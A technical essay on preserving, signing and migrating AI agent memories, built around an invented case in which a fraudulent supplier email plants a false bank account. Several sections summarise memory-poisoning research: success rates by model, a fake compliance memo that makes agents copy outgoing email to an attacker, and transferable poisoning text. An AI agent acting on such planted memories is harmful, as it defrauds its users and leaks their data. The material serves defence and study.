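The Open Archival Information System (OAIS) is a reference model of what an archive has to do. A standards body for space agencies wrote it, and the current text is ISO's *Space Data System Practices* (2025). The metadata organisation Dublin Core explains that OAIS is a conceptual framework and prescribes no software. "Open" refers to the process of developing the standard, so an OAIS archive can be closed to the public.

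An OAIS archive packages each record with five kinds of information needed to preserve it. For the user's £5,000 limit, the company could fill them in like this:

| OAIS category | Entry for the £5,000 limit |
|---|---|
| Provenance | The user typed it on 10 January; the accounts agent stored it |
| Reference | Memory mem-0110-02 |
| Fixity | SHA-256 hash of the text |
| Context | The session in which the user set the limit |
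| Access rights | The user, the finance team and the auditor may read it |

Access rights cover who may see or use a record, not whether the record may direct a payment. Archives have little need to control the latter, because an archivist who reads an old payment instruction wouldn't carry it out the way an agent might.

OAIS leaves open how to write these details down. For events, many archives use PREMIS, a vocabulary set out in the Library of Congress' *PREMIS Data Dictionary for Preservation Metadata, Version 3.0* (2015). It describes objects, events, rights and agents, where an "agent" can be a person, an organisation or a program. There are about fifty standard event types, such as virus checks, redaction and replication. The example in METS's *Digital provenance metadata*, part of the documentation for a format that packages archival metadata, is a validation at intake. A fixity check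 on the memory of the false bank account might look like this:

| PREMIS field | Value |
|---|---|
| eventIdentifier | fixity-0401-07 |
| eventType | fixity check |
| eventDateTime | 1 April, 02:00 |
| eventOutcome | pass |
| linkingAgentIdentifier | hash-checking program, version 2.3 |
| linkingObjectIdentifier | mem-0112-07 |

PROV is better suited to describing where something came from. The web standards body W3C adopted it in April 2013, with the main definitions by Moreau and Missier (2013), in *PROV-DM*. It has three basic parts, which the documentation for the Python library prov illustrates with everyday cases. An entity is a thing, such as a document. An activity happens over time, such as editing the document. An agent bears some responsibility for either. Four statements would describe how the false memory came about:

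- used(summarising, supplier-email)
- wasGeneratedBy(bank-memory, summarising)
- wasAssociatedWith(summarising, accounts-agent)
- wasDerivedFrom(bank-memory, supplier-email)

The last statement is the link that is lost when an agent's summary presents outside content as the user's own history. PROV can also attribute the email to someone. Naming the supplier would turn the fraudster's claim into official provenance, so it would be safer to attribute the email to an unknown sender and record the displayed address as a detail. An agent can write a false PROV statement as easily as a true one, so it matters which program writes these statements and who signs them.

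### Converting a signed record

Archivists disagree about what to do when a signed file has to move to a new format. If an archive converts a signed document to PDF because current software can barely open the original, the bytes change and the old signature won't verify against the new file. The author may no longer be alive to sign it again.

German practice is to keep the original signed document. TR-ESOR, a technical guideline from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, uses evidence records and timely renewal to preserve the document's evidential value. The archive can add a converted copy for readers, but the original bytes remain the evidence, so an outsider can check the signature without having to trust the archive. But the archive must never miss a renewal and must keep some way to read the old format. The renewed evidence also doesn't show that the converted copy has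 the same meaning as the original.

Work from InterPARES, the international project that includes InterPARES Trust, gives the custodian a larger role. On this view, a signature mainly protects a record on its way from the author to the archive. The archive checks the signature on arrival, records the result, and then vouches for the record through controlled access and documented procedures. It can convert the file when necessary because the signature doesn't need to verify again. But if the archive discards the original, later readers can't repeat the check and have to trust that the archive did it properly.

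TrustChain, a proposal from the same research community, reduces dependence on a single archive by recording the result of the signature check in a shared ledger. Readers can look it up there after the certificate has expired, and one archive would find it hard to change the result unnoticed. However, if one institution checks the signature and the others merely copy its answer, a mistake ends up in every copy of the ledger. Converting a file also remains a problem, because the new file has a different hash and somebody has to vouch that its content is the same.

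The dispute matters less for agent memories than for old documents, because most memories are short plain text and a company can easily keep the signed original beside any converted copy. If the conversion is a fixed program, such as one that renames fields in a JSON record, an auditor can run it again on the original and compare the hashes. This doesn't work when a language model rewrites the memory, because a second run may produce different words. It is better to treat the rewritten text as a new memory with the old one as its parent. Rebuilding the search index for a new model doesn't change the signed text.

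### Who can be the custodian of an agent's memory?

Relying on a national archive is reasonable partly because the archive didn't write the records and gains nothing by changing them. But the accounts agent writes its own memories, its software stores and sometimes rewrites them, and the fraudster's email targets that same agent. If the email fools the agent into noting that the user confirmed the account, the agent's log will contain a confirmation the user never gave.

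A draft hosted by the IETF (2026) uses the term *self-licensing* for when an agent generates a statement and later treats it as if an outside source had supported it. It uses *semantic laundering* for when weakly supported data gains undeserved credibility by passing through a trusted tool.

An agent therefore can't be its own archive, and another component has to record where content came from when it arrives, without relying on the model. OpenClaw's *Memory provenance plan* (2026), which the project accepted on 25 August, is an attempt at this. OpenClaw's agents consolidate their memories in a background process called dreaming. Before the plan, the software had no reliable way to trace a consolidated memory back to the sessions behind it. Under the plan, ordinary code records each entry's source sessions and classifies their origin as owner, agent, untrusted or system. When the model merges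 entries, the code labels the result with the origins of all the merged entries. The model never handles this information, so a persuasive email can't get it to change a label.

The plan is mainly meant to make deletion possible. An operator who discovers the fraud can tell the software to forget the session of 12 January. The software then removes every consolidated entry that came even partly from that session and prevents later dreaming from learning the content again. If the agent had merged the false account and the user's £5,000 limit into one entry, the software would delete both. The operator could run dreaming again to recover whatever the other sessions still support.

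The plan has two important gaps. When an agent edits its memory files directly during a session, the software reports the affected file to the operator but doesn't change the file or record an origin for each edited line. Entries with no provenance also stay available for recall. An attacker who gets the agent to edit a file directly would therefore avoid the most reliable part of the record.

OpenClaw's command to forget a session also deletes the records of which memory entries came from it. An archive would more likely withdraw a disputed record from use and keep it as evidence. The command leaves the session transcript in place, but a company that expects an investigation should copy the memory entries and the records of their origins before running it.

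The German approach seems the better starting point for agents, because few companies have a custodian independent enough to replace the original evidence. The company should still adopt the intake check that InterPARES emphasises, since some evidence doesn't last. For example, many mail servers use a scheme called DKIM to sign outgoing messages, which recipients check with a key published by the sending domain. The domain may withdraw that key within months, so software that could check the supplier's email on 12 January might be unable to do so in September. Even a successful check would show only that the message came from the stated domain, which the fraudster might have registered to resemble the supplier's. The intake check should therefore also compare the domain with the one in the supplier register.

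### Formats proposed for agents in 2026

Agent software has been slow to adopt these practices. In March 2026, Chen and colleagues reviewed twelve agent defences in *Clawed and Dangerous* and found that none explicitly protected stored memory. Several formats from 2026 could help, but none of those described here is a finished standard.

*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) has the broadest scope. One signed record holds a whole session, including messages, tool calls, tool results, system events and, where available, the model's reasoning. For 12 January, the record would show the supplier's email arriving as a tool result and the agent's request to save the account. It also identifies the model and, separately, the program that made the recording, which is useful because, as Birkholz and colleagues warn, an agent that controls its own recording can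 omit or falsify entries.

The signature can't reveal changes made before signing, so it matters how soon the software signs. The format also puts a summary with the session's start time in a header that the signature doesn't cover, so that programs can read it quickly. An attacker could change that time without invalidating the signature. Verifiers should rely instead on the session times inside the signed record, although the format makes those optional. For anything in dispute, they should also use an outside timestamp.

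How long a company keeps these records matters as much as their format. According to Birkholz and colleagues, the EU AI Act requires companies to keep logs for at least six months, possibly longer in financial services, and the payment card industry's security standard requires at least twelve. They recommend at least twelve months. A company that kept its record of the January session for only six months could delete it on 12 July, ten weeks before the request to pay the supplier.

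Rampalli (2026), in *Binding Per-Action Authorization and Memory Provenance into Agent Action Capsules*, starts from the action instead of the session. An Agent Action Capsule, which a separate draft defines, is a signed record of what an agent did or was stopped from doing. Rampalli adds three main fields to it:

- a reference to the permission for the action;
- a hash that commits to the state of the agent's memory at the time;
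- a claim by the record's producer that the decision used no quarantined memories.

This would record a case that an ordinary log misses, where the agent had permission to make a payment but made it because of a memory from an untrusted source. However, a basic verifier ignores the added fields, so a compromised producer could falsely state that no quarantined memory played a part and the Capsule would still pass. A fuller check consults the memory service, which must still be running and have kept the old state. The check must also work out which memories influenced the decision, the same problem that makes lineage weights unreliable. Rampalli's companion format for permissions uses a symmetric key, so an outside auditor checking permissions would need a secret that could also be used to forge them.

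The example entry from Chen and colleagues is closest to what an agent would store with each memory. It has fields for the session, the user's intent, the tool that supplied the content, a trust label, an expiry date and a signature. It also shows how easily a detailed record can go wrong. According to the source field, the agent learned the user's preferred testing tool by reading a file, yet the label is "user-preference:trusted". The paper's matching audit log labels the output of the same tool call "tool-output:workspace-scoped", so the file's contents were relabeled as a trusted user preference somewhere between the log and the memory entry.

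The memory's creation time is also about a second before the logged time of the file read that supposedly produced it. A real log might have a delay this long, but software could easily check that no memory is older than its source, and that none is more trusted than its source unless somebody has confirmed it.

The entry also combines fixed facts with fields that change, such as the date of last retrieval and whether the memory is in quarantine. Chen and colleagues do not specify exactly which fields the signature covers. If it covers all of them, every retrieval invalidates the signature by changing the date, but if it covers only the text, an attacker can change the trust label and the signature will still be valid.

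In *Architecture and Data Model for Persistent Memory in Agentic Systems*, Infantado and Leroux (2026) avoid this by never editing a memory in place. Every change to its content or status creates a new version and an entry in an append-only log. A memory can be unverified, corroborated, disputed or rejected, and they note that even a corroborated memory may be false. Their provenance fields follow the concepts in PROV. Signatures and hashes are optional, so a company could follow the whole design and still have no proof to show an outside auditor.

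None of these formats shows exactly which text the model received in September. Ferro and Schrock (2026), in *Signed Memory Projection Records for Verifiable AI Context Delivery*, propose a signed record of the memories that the software selected and the exact bytes it delivered. They don't claim that the model received or used them, and they note that such a record can't repair bad provenance at the source.

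| Proposal | What one record covers | What the September investigator would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Birkholz and colleagues | One session | A link from the January session to the September payment |
| Rampalli | One action, with references to its permission and the memory state | The memories themselves |
| Chen and colleagues | One memory | The model's name and outside evidence of the date |
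| Infantado and Leroux | One version of a memory | Required signatures |
| Ferro and Schrock | The memory text delivered for one request | Evidence of whether the model used it |

### A record for the false bank account

The company could combine the useful parts of these formats. In the invented record below, a memory service separate from the model fills in the fields and holds the agent's signing key. The last column shows who can vouch for each value, because one signature over the whole record can make all the values look equally well supported.

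| Field | Value on 12 January | Who can vouch for it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | mem-0112-07, version 1 | Memory service |
| Text | "The supplier's new account is 12345678" | Accounts agent, but only as its own wording |
| Kind of content | A claim from outside the company | Memory service, based on the source |
| Writer | Accounts agent, with the model's name and version | Memory service |
| Source | Email mail-0112-31, its hash and the position of the account number in it | Memory service |
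| Sender | Unknown; the displayed address is a detail | Nobody |
| Intake check | DKIM signature valid; domain not in the supplier register | Mail server and supplier register |
| Activity | Summarising incoming mail in session sess-0112-04 | Memory service |
| Parents | mail-0112-31, weight 1.0 | Memory service |
| Trust label | External | Memory service, by a fixed rule |
| Policy in force | Version 3, with no rule about the source of payment details | The company |
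| Time of writing | 10:14 | Memory service's own clock |
| Signature | Agent's January key, over all the fields above | Anyone with the public key and its history |

Recording the account number's position follows Wang and colleagues, who identify each piece of evidence by its event, field and range of characters. The position lets an investigator go straight to the line of the email that the agent relied on, instead of guessing.

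The record contains no permission to make payments. Permissions belong in a separately signed policy, as in Alpay and Alpay's design, so when the rules change on 1 August, the company can apply the new policy without altering a record from January.

Everything that happens later goes into an append-only log, where the memory service signs each entry with the key in use at the time.

| Date | Event | Result |
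|---|---|---|
| 12 January, 11:00 | Timestamp | Tokens from two authorities cover the batch |
| 31 March | Archive timestamp | Covers the tokens, the certificates and the revocation evidence |
| First day of each month | Fixity check | Pass |
| 20 September, 09:30 | Delivery to the model | The log keeps a hash of the exact text |
| 20 September, 09:31 | Payment request | The gate refuses and alerts the user |
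| 20 September, 10:05 | Call to the supplier on a number already on file | The supplier denies changing banks |
| 20 September, 10:10 | Change of status | Unverified to rejected |

The phone call is the only event that provides evidence about whether the account is genuine.

The rejection also has to cover any memories the agent derived from this one. If the agent rewrote its supplier notes in February, the new memory lists mem-0112-07 as a parent, so the service can find it and any later rewrites by following the parent links forward. The service should exclude them all from retrieval until somebody reviews them. The January record stays in the archive with its signature intact, in case the bank or the police need it.

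## What a new model does to old memories

On 15 June, the company in the invented example replaces the model that runs its accounts agent. The stored memories and their signatures stay the same, but the agent may use the memories differently, which a signature check can't detect. If the company also replaces the embedding model, which turns text into numbers for searching, the same request may bring back different memories. The new language model may also interpret the same words differently, for example by treating the £5,000 limit as a daily total instead of a limit on each payment.

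### Sign the text, not the index

A memory's signature should cover its text and the record of its origin, but not its vector, the list of numbers that the search index stores for it. The vector depends on the embedding model, so a signature that included it would fail after the company rebuilt the index with a new model, even if the memory hadn't changed. Leaving the vector out loses little, because anyone with the text and the embedding model can recompute it. A summary has its own signature and a record of the memories it was made from, so the company can also replace it without changing those memories.

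The index still needs some protection, because an intruder who can edit it could give the false account a vector very close to that of "pay the supplier" without invalidating any signatures. The company should log each rebuild with the embedding model's version, the rules for splitting text and a hash of the finished index. An auditor can then recompute a sample of vectors from the signed text and compare them with the index, allowing for small rounding differences.

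Companies also need the original text to repair old memories. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, had two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, compress 48 synthetic histories into notes and then take over each other's notes. When the new model rewrote the notes without the original history, it never reached 90% of the accuracy it had with its own notes. With the history, Qwen reached that level for 34 of the 48, but Llama reached it for none because it ran out of output space every time. In a related test, Llama dropped exact identifiers in 46% of its rewrites, which is worrying if the memory holds account numbers.

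Memory held as learned numbers is harder to move to a new model than memory held as text. In *RPMem* (2026), the accumulated memory could still be used after a change of model, but only with a newly adapted decoder. After a move from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 85.4% with the old component for merging new sessions into memory and 91.4% with one trained for the new model. A company that signs such a memory should also keep the matching decoder, or auditors won't be able to interpret the memory.

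### Rebuilding the search index

A company has to convert every memory again and build a new index when it changes its embedding model, but not when it changes only the language model. Goyal and Ray tested moving from one version of an embedding model to the next.

| Index | Needed evidence retrieved | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Old vectors only | 48.5% | 42.6% |
| Half old, half new | 52.1% | 47.5% |
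| New vectors only | 60.0% | 54.5% |

The half-converted index achieved less than half of the possible gain. Both model versions produce lists of 1,024 numbers, so the database accepts the mixture without an error, but comparing a query encoded by the new version with a memory encoded by the old one is unreliable. If the company converted only the memories it stored after 15 June, the user's January limit could become harder to find. It is safer to build a complete second index, test it and then switch over. In the experiment, a full conversion cost about 1.3 cents per history.

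A complete rebuild can also bring back a memory that the old index rarely returned. Goyal and Ray measured accuracy on harmless histories, but better search would presumably also return relevant false accounts more often.

### Same store, different reader

Goyal and Ray's main experiment separates the model that writes a store from the model that reads it. They compared free-form notes with a structured store, where the model fills in fixed fields such as a project's deadline. These are the shares of questions each reader answered correctly:

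| Store | Written by | Llama reads | Qwen reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | Llama | 37.6% | 33.9% |
| Notes | Qwen | 47.5% | 47.2% |
| Fixed fields | Llama | 84.6% | 98.8% |
| Fixed fields | Qwen | 84.5% | 98.8% |

The paper's headline figures come from changing the model that wrote the notes while keeping the model that reads them. Qwen scored 13.3 points lower with Llama's notes than with its own, and Llama scored 9.9 points higher with Qwen's. A company that upgrades its model instead keeps its stored notes and changes the reader. The paper's table shows that changing the reader made little difference to scores, which fell 3.7 points in one direction and rose 0.3 in the other. Most of the loss happened when a model wrote the notes. In a preliminary check, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the required evidence and Llama's kept 64.5%.

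The paper's conclusion that fixed fields "transfer reliably" therefore applies to changes of writer. Changing the reader changed accuracy by about 14 points. Fixed fields still seem a good choice for the £5,000 limit, since a field such as "applies to: each payment" leaves the new model less to interpret. However, Goyal and Ray designed their fields around the test questions, and real memories won't fit fixed fields as neatly.

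### Inherited habits

A new model can also pick up bad habits from its predecessor's records. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, switched models partway through sequences of shopping, travel-planning and web-search tasks and passed on the full history. A strong model generally did worse after inheriting a weak model's history, and a weak model did better after inheriting a strong one's. The pattern was weaker but still present when they compared only histories with the same successes and failures, so earlier mistakes don't fully explain it.

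They measured how far the new model's behaviour moved towards the old model's:

shift = (new model with inherited history − new model with own history) / (old model − new model with own history)

A shift of zero means the old records did not change the new model's behavior, and a shift of one means the new model behaves like the old one. Suppose the new accounts model normally checks the supplier register before 80% of payments, and the old one did so before 20%. If the new model checks before 30% of payments after inheriting the old records, the shift is (30 − 80) / (20 − 80) = 0.83. In the shopping tasks, Qwen3.5-27B normally mentioned budgets and verification more often than the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B. When given the smaller model's history, it mentioned them about as rarely as the smaller model did.

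Summarising the history reduced these shifts, but it improved performance only when the larger model took over from the smaller. The larger model completed 23.7% of the remaining tasks with the full history and 29.9% with summaries. When the smaller model took over, summaries cut its score from 28.6% to 14.7%. For an upgrade to a stronger model, the company could give the agent summaries of old work and keep the signed originals for auditors. Choi and colleagues didn't test attacks. An agent that stores short notes instead of full histories would probably inherit fewer habits.

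### Which models act on a planted memory

By 15 June, the agent has already stored the false account, so what the new model does after retrieving a false memory matters more here than how well it resists storing one. Pulipaka and colleagues measured these separately for goals that require the agent to take an action, and the results can differ widely.

| Model | Stored the planted memory | Acted on it, once retrieved for a related request |
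|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 80% |

A company that moved from GPT-5.5 to Claude Sonnet 4.6 would store far fewer new poisoned memories. But judging by these figures, the risk from an old one would fall only from 79% to 60%. The risk also depends on the software around the model. GPT-5.5 stored planted memories less often when Pulipaka and colleagues presented documents and memory tools in the style of Claude or Gemini. An upgrade that changes the agent software as well as the model could therefore change the risk in ways a comparison of models would miss. For example, moving a store from OpenClaw to Hermes, the two agents that Dash and colleagues compared, would load into every session memories that the model previously had to search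 for.

Newer model versions aren't reliably safer. Leong tested 29 hosted models with a fake compliance memo that tells the agent to copy outgoing email to an outside address. The agent reads the memo in one session, does two ordinary tasks in later sessions, and can then follow the stored rule when the user asks for a status email. The table shows how often selected models sent an email to the attacker.

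| Model | User asks for a draft | User supplies the content and asks the agent to send it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 of 10 | not tested |
| GPT-5.1 | 10 of 10 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 of 10 | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 40 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 of 40 | not tested |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0 of 40 | 5 of 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 40 | 6 of 20 |

Upgrading from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 would have made this attack much more likely to work. GPT-5.4's apparent improvement in the first column comes from runs in which it sent no email to anyone. Leong classes a model as a "latent carrier" if it never sends the email but has the attacker's address in memory in at least 80% of runs. GPT-5.4 met that definition, then leaked the email every time the user asked it to send one. A model's label can therefore depend on how a single request is worded.

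Attackers can also prepare text that works on models they haven't seen. In *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tuned malicious content on three combinations of language and embedding model, then tried it on others. An attack succeeded if the agent stored and retrieved the content, then answered or acted as the attacker intended. The success rate was 71–74% on the combinations used for tuning, 73–74% when both models were new to the attacker, and 58–64% when the agent framework and memory system were new as well. In a separate test, with the text retuned for each setup, changing the language model moved the success rate by at most ten percentage points, and changing the embedding model moved it by at most three.

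These rates vary much less than Leong's. One likely reason is that Leong used the same memo throughout, while Zang and colleagues searched for wording that worked on several models at once. An upgrade may therefore disable a crude planted memory, but a company shouldn't count on it to disable one written by a careful attacker.

### The missing experiment

None of these attack studies follows a single poisoned store from the model that wrote it to that model's replacement. Pulipaka and colleagues come close by testing every model's response to planted memories, whether or not that model would have stored them. Zang and colleagues expose each agent to the same text, but each agent writes its own memory. Leong paired one model as writer with another as reader, but a bug, since fixed, discarded the attacker's rule when the agent saved it. Leong has not repeated the test and says it doesn't demonstrate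 transfer.

The experiment would combine Goyal and Ray's design with planted memories:

1. One model builds a store of genuine and planted memories, and the researchers freeze it and record its hash.
2. The old and new models handle the same requests from identical copies, with the same index.
3. The researchers rebuild the index and repeat the test with each model.
4. They place each planted memory directly in the context window, to separate how a model reads it from whether the search finds it.
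5. They swap the models' roles and start again.

The old model's wording could matter a great deal. When Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 kept the attacker's address in Leong's tests, they kept it inside a security warning. A store inherited from GPT-5.1 might instead contain a plain instruction to forward email, and nobody seems to have tested whether those Claude models would follow it. There is some reason for concern. When Leong asked GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 to send an email, they leaked it in 11 of the 17 runs where memory held a plain instruction, and in none of the 23 runs where memory held a warning, a request for verification or no such record. This is only a correlation, because each model wrote its own memory.

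### Signed statements of which model wrote a memory

If a model later proves easy to poison, the company will want a list of every memory that model wrote. The memory service can record the model's name, but an auditor then has to trust the company's record. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes that the model's provider sign each output. The signature covers hashes of the output, the request and the model's weights, along with the time and the model's name and version. A separate signed statement links the signing key to the deployed model.

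The design needs some changes to work for old memories. It recommends rotating signing keys at least monthly and removing each old public key from the provider's list after another 30 days. The provider archives the key, but an auditor in September would be better off if the company had saved its own copy in January. The company also has to keep the model's complete output, because the signature covers all of it and can't verify a single extracted memory. A customer who can't inspect the weights still has to rely on the provider's word, or a signed report from its hardware, for which model was running.

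Sharif's proposal is an individual draft, not a standard, and the March 2026 version expired on 2 October. Even a mature version would identify only the model that wrote the false account, not the source of the account number.

### Moving an agent to a new model

A careless migration can lose memories, or leave two copies of an agent paying the same invoice. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, treat an agent's identity, memory and code as the parts that must continue, and its model, agent software and server as replaceable. Their protocol has six phases:

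1. *Quiesce and fence.* The old agent accepts no new work, and the system rejects anything it later attempts under its old authority number.
2. *Checkpoint.* The software records the versions of the identity, memory and code, along with unfinished tasks.
3. *Validate.* It checks hashes and formats, and whether the new setup can do what the tasks require.
4. *Bind.* It connects the new model, accounts and credentials.
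5. *Rehydrate.* It loads the saved state and opens fresh sessions.
6. *Verify and resume.* It runs health checks, obtains a new authority number, settles any action whose outcome is unclear and continues the old tasks.

The protocol also requires memory to keep its recorded history and any change in the agent's abilities to be visible. Fencing works only on software that complies with it, so if the old accounts agent still has working bank credentials somewhere, the company must revoke them.

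Zhao and Zhao moved an existing agent between two computers, then from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude Code, and then from Slack to Telegram. The hashes of its identity and memory matched throughout, and it kept the same code version and 22 past task identifiers. In a more controlled study, they moved small arithmetic tasks from Codex to another assistant, Muse, and back. All five ordinary round trips succeeded on the first attempt, as did five comparison runs without a move. In another run, they killed the process during the task, and the agent recovered, rejected an outdated reply and finished the task once.

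These tests are good evidence that the software can carry state from one model to another, at least under supervision. They don't show that the new model behaves like the old one, and none of them included a poisoned memory. Zhao and Zhao warn that continuity doesn't make a remembered goal safe or authorised. Their protocol would carry over the false bank account too, so the company needs to test how the new model uses its memories before the agent resumes.

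### Re-testing on 15 June

Re-testing at upgrade means running the new model on a frozen copy of the existing memories, with payments and other actions simulated, and comparing its results with the old model's before the new model goes live. The company should test the old model early, because the provider may retire it on the day of the switch.

Choosing the requests is the hard part, because nobody knows what will trigger a dormant memory. One approach is to write a request about the subject of each memory. Pulipaka and colleagues found that planted memories come back far more often for related requests, so these requests are much more likely to expose a problem than a general set of questions.

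An agent that stores 20 memories a day would have about 3,100 by 15 June, too many to test thoroughly. The company could start with memories that came from outside and could affect a payment, a message or a file. For each one, it should ask for a real action as well as a draft, given what happened with GPT-5.4. These results for the accounts agent are invented:

| Test request | Old model | New model |
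|---|---|---|
| "Which account does the supplier use?" | Gives the new account and mentions the email | Gives the new account as a fact |
| "Draft a £3,000 payment to the supplier." | Leaves the account blank | Fills in the new account |
| "Pay the supplier £3,000." | Asks the user to confirm the account | Pays the new account |
| "Pay these two £3,000 invoices today." | Pays both | Asks first, because the total exceeds £5,000 |

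The first three rows would alert the company to the false account 97 days before the real payment request. The last row shows that somebody should ask the user what the limit meant, though it isn't an attack. The answer should go in a new signed memory, and the January one should stay as it is.

A test with no failures is weak evidence if it had only a few runs. If the model does nothing wrong in n independent runs, the upper end of the 95% interval that Leong uses for its failure rate is about 3.84 / (n + 3.84). This gives 28% for 10 runs, 9% for 40 and 1% for 380. GPT-5.5 leaked nothing in its first 10 runs, but a day later it leaked in 8 of the next 30. Hosted models can also change without a new name, so the company should repeat the most important tests from time to time.

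The test can be faulty. GPT-5.1 leaked nothing in 10 runs with Leong's memory bug, but leaked in all 10 with the bug fixed. The company can guard against this by including a harmless planted instruction that the old model is known to follow. If neither model follows it, the test may not be delivering memories properly.

To check ordinary accuracy quickly, Goyal and Ray tried a 20-question test. Its results tracked accuracy on the other 140 questions fairly well, but with an average error of about ten percentage points. They recommend using the test to stop obviously bad upgrades, but not to approve upgrades.

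A gate outside the model, like the one in MemLineage, would be a better safeguard for payments than any number of clean test runs, because the gate's rules stay the same when the model changes. The company should still log the re-test with the versions of both models, the hash of the store and the index used. A pass applies only to that combination, which changes as soon as the agent adds a memory.

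## Deciding whether an old memory may still be used

Suppose all the evidence about the false bank account survives until 20 September. The signature verifies, the timestamps date the memory to January, and the new model interprets it just as the old one did. The accounts agent still shouldn't pay into that account, so a rule shouldn't allow the payment just because the record passes these checks.

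### Valid then, inadmissible now

*Historical validity* concerns how somebody made a memory, and *present admissibility* whether the agent may use it now. The two depend on different things:

- valid(memory; keys and rules on the day of writing)
- admissible(memory, purpose; evidence and rules today)

Only the second line includes purpose. A memory's historical validity doesn't depend on how it will be used, but the same memory can be admissible for answering a question and inadmissible for making a payment.

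The false account is valid and inadmissible. The argument has four premises:

1. Whether somebody made a record properly depends on the keys and rules of that day.
2. On 12 January, the agent had permission to save notes from incoming mail, it signed with its current key, and no rule restricted the source of payment details.
3. Whether the agent may use a record for a payment depends on the rules on the day of the payment.
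4. On 20 September, the rules require payment details to come from a confirmed source, and nobody has confirmed this one.

The first two premises make the memory historically valid, and the last two make it inadmissible for the payment.

The second premise is the easiest to dispute, because a fraudster caused the agent to write the note. Under a stricter definition, no record produced by fraud would be properly made. But then nobody could establish historical validity from the record and its evidence, since a genuine change of bank would have left the same record and evidence. A verifier can at least check whether a record meets the narrow definition.

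The first premise is consistent with the case of the stolen key, where the company learns in April that a thief had the key in February. The rules of February haven't changed, but the company now knows more about what happened then, and that can change the verdict on a February memory.

A memory can also become inadmissible without any new rule. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that follows poisoned memories from storage to repair, gives the example of a PDF with a payment procedure valid only until 30 June. The agent stores the payment details without the end date, and on 13 July it pays an invoice into an obsolete account. If the software had kept the end date in its own field, a simple date comparison would have stopped the payment.

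### Does a new rule destroy useful memories?

At 20 memories a day, the agent has stored about 4,000 by the time the new policy arrives on 1 August. Few will have a confirmed source, because nobody asked for one when the agent wrote them. Applying the policy to all of them could wipe out months of useful work. Li and colleagues' tests of Louck's strict rule about sources showed that this risk is real.

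One reply is that the policy governs the September payment, not the January note, so it can restrict what the agent does with a memory while leaving the memory readable. Ouyang and Hou designed MemLineage's gate this way.

This reply is incomplete, because a person may act on what the agent recalls. If the agent tells the user "the supplier's account is 12345678", the user might type that number into the bank's website. An answer based on such a memory should therefore include its source, as in "an unconfirmed email of 12 January gave this account number".

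The company can also restore a memory to full use by confirming it again. Somebody calls the supplier on a number already on file, and the memory service stores the result as a new signed record with the old one as a parent. The January record stays unchanged. The company doesn't have to confirm 4,000 memories in August, because most will never be needed and the agent can ask for confirmation when an action first depends on one.

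If the person who could confirm a memory has left, the agent may still have to do without it for payments. That seems reasonable for a bank account but would be absurd for a preferred date format, so the company should write the policy around particular actions.

### A check at the time of reading

The following procedure combines the tools from earlier sections. It has three outcomes: use, use with limits, and refuse.

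1. *State the purpose.* For an action, list each detail that comes from memory, such as the account number.
2. *Check the signature and date.* Use the key history to find the right public key, and an independent timestamp to show that the signature existed while that key was good. If either check fails, refuse. If a certificate or some revocation data is missing, allow use with limits at most.
3. *Check the status.* Refuse a memory that somebody has withdrawn, quarantined or replaced, or whose own end date has passed.
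4. *Check the origin.* Read the trust label that the memory inherited from its parents.
5. *Apply today's policy* to this kind of content, from this origin, for this purpose. The policy may allow full use, allow only recall with the source attached, or allow nothing.
6. *Log the decision* with the memory's version, the policy's version, the purpose and the outcome.

The last step matters when someone asks a year later why the agent paid. *Clawed and Dangerous*, by Chen and colleagues, classifies silent policy drift as a failure in its own right. A log of policy versions would expose that drift.

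The software has to run this check twice. The first check happens at retrieval, before it is clear what the model will do with the memory, so it can only determine whether the model may read the text. If the model then proposes a payment, the gate repeats the check with the payment as the purpose.

Refusing to use a memory can be unsafe. If the £5,000 limit fails its signature check and the software drops it, the agent has no limit. An intruder could then remove the limit by damaging one byte of the signature. When a memory that restricts the agent fails a check, the software should stop the affected actions and alert somebody.

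On 20 September, the user asks the agent to pay the supplier £3,000. The two January memories fare as follows.

| Step | The £5,000 limit | The false bank account |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Decide whether to ask the user first | Supply the account number for a payment |
| Signature and date | Pass: January key, January timestamps | Pass: January key, January timestamps |
| Status | Active, no end date | Active, unverified |
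| Origin | Trusted: the user said it | External: an unknown sender's email |
| Today's policy | Users may set limits | Payment details need a confirmed source |
| Outcome | Use | Refuse for the payment; use with limits for recall |

The agent can't make a £3,000 payment because it has no confirmed account number to send the money to. The limit allows the payment, whether it applies to each payment or to the day's total, provided there are no others that day.

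The table applies only if the check receives both memories, but the search may miss the limit. The company should load every active limit before each payment, or enter the limit as a policy.

### MutMem: keep the suspect text and label it

The status step needs a record of who judged a memory suspect, when, and on what evidence. *MutMem* provides one without deleting or editing anything. The software attaches a label to each memory: unverified, suspected poison, likely poison, confirmed poison or refuted. It signs each change of label and links it to the one before. In simplified form:

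label hash(n) = H(memory ID, label, confidence, hash of the text, signed event, label hash(n−1))

The signed event records the detector's version and the signals it found. If the supplier really did change banks, the company can add a "refuted" label, and the earlier suspicion stays on record. If somebody edits the database to remove a label, the verifier detects the gap.

A separate mechanism changes how readily the agent retrieves a memory. Each good or bad outcome counts as +1 or −1, and the software updates the memory's weight:

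new weight = old weight × exp(0.2 × tanh(sum of outcomes))

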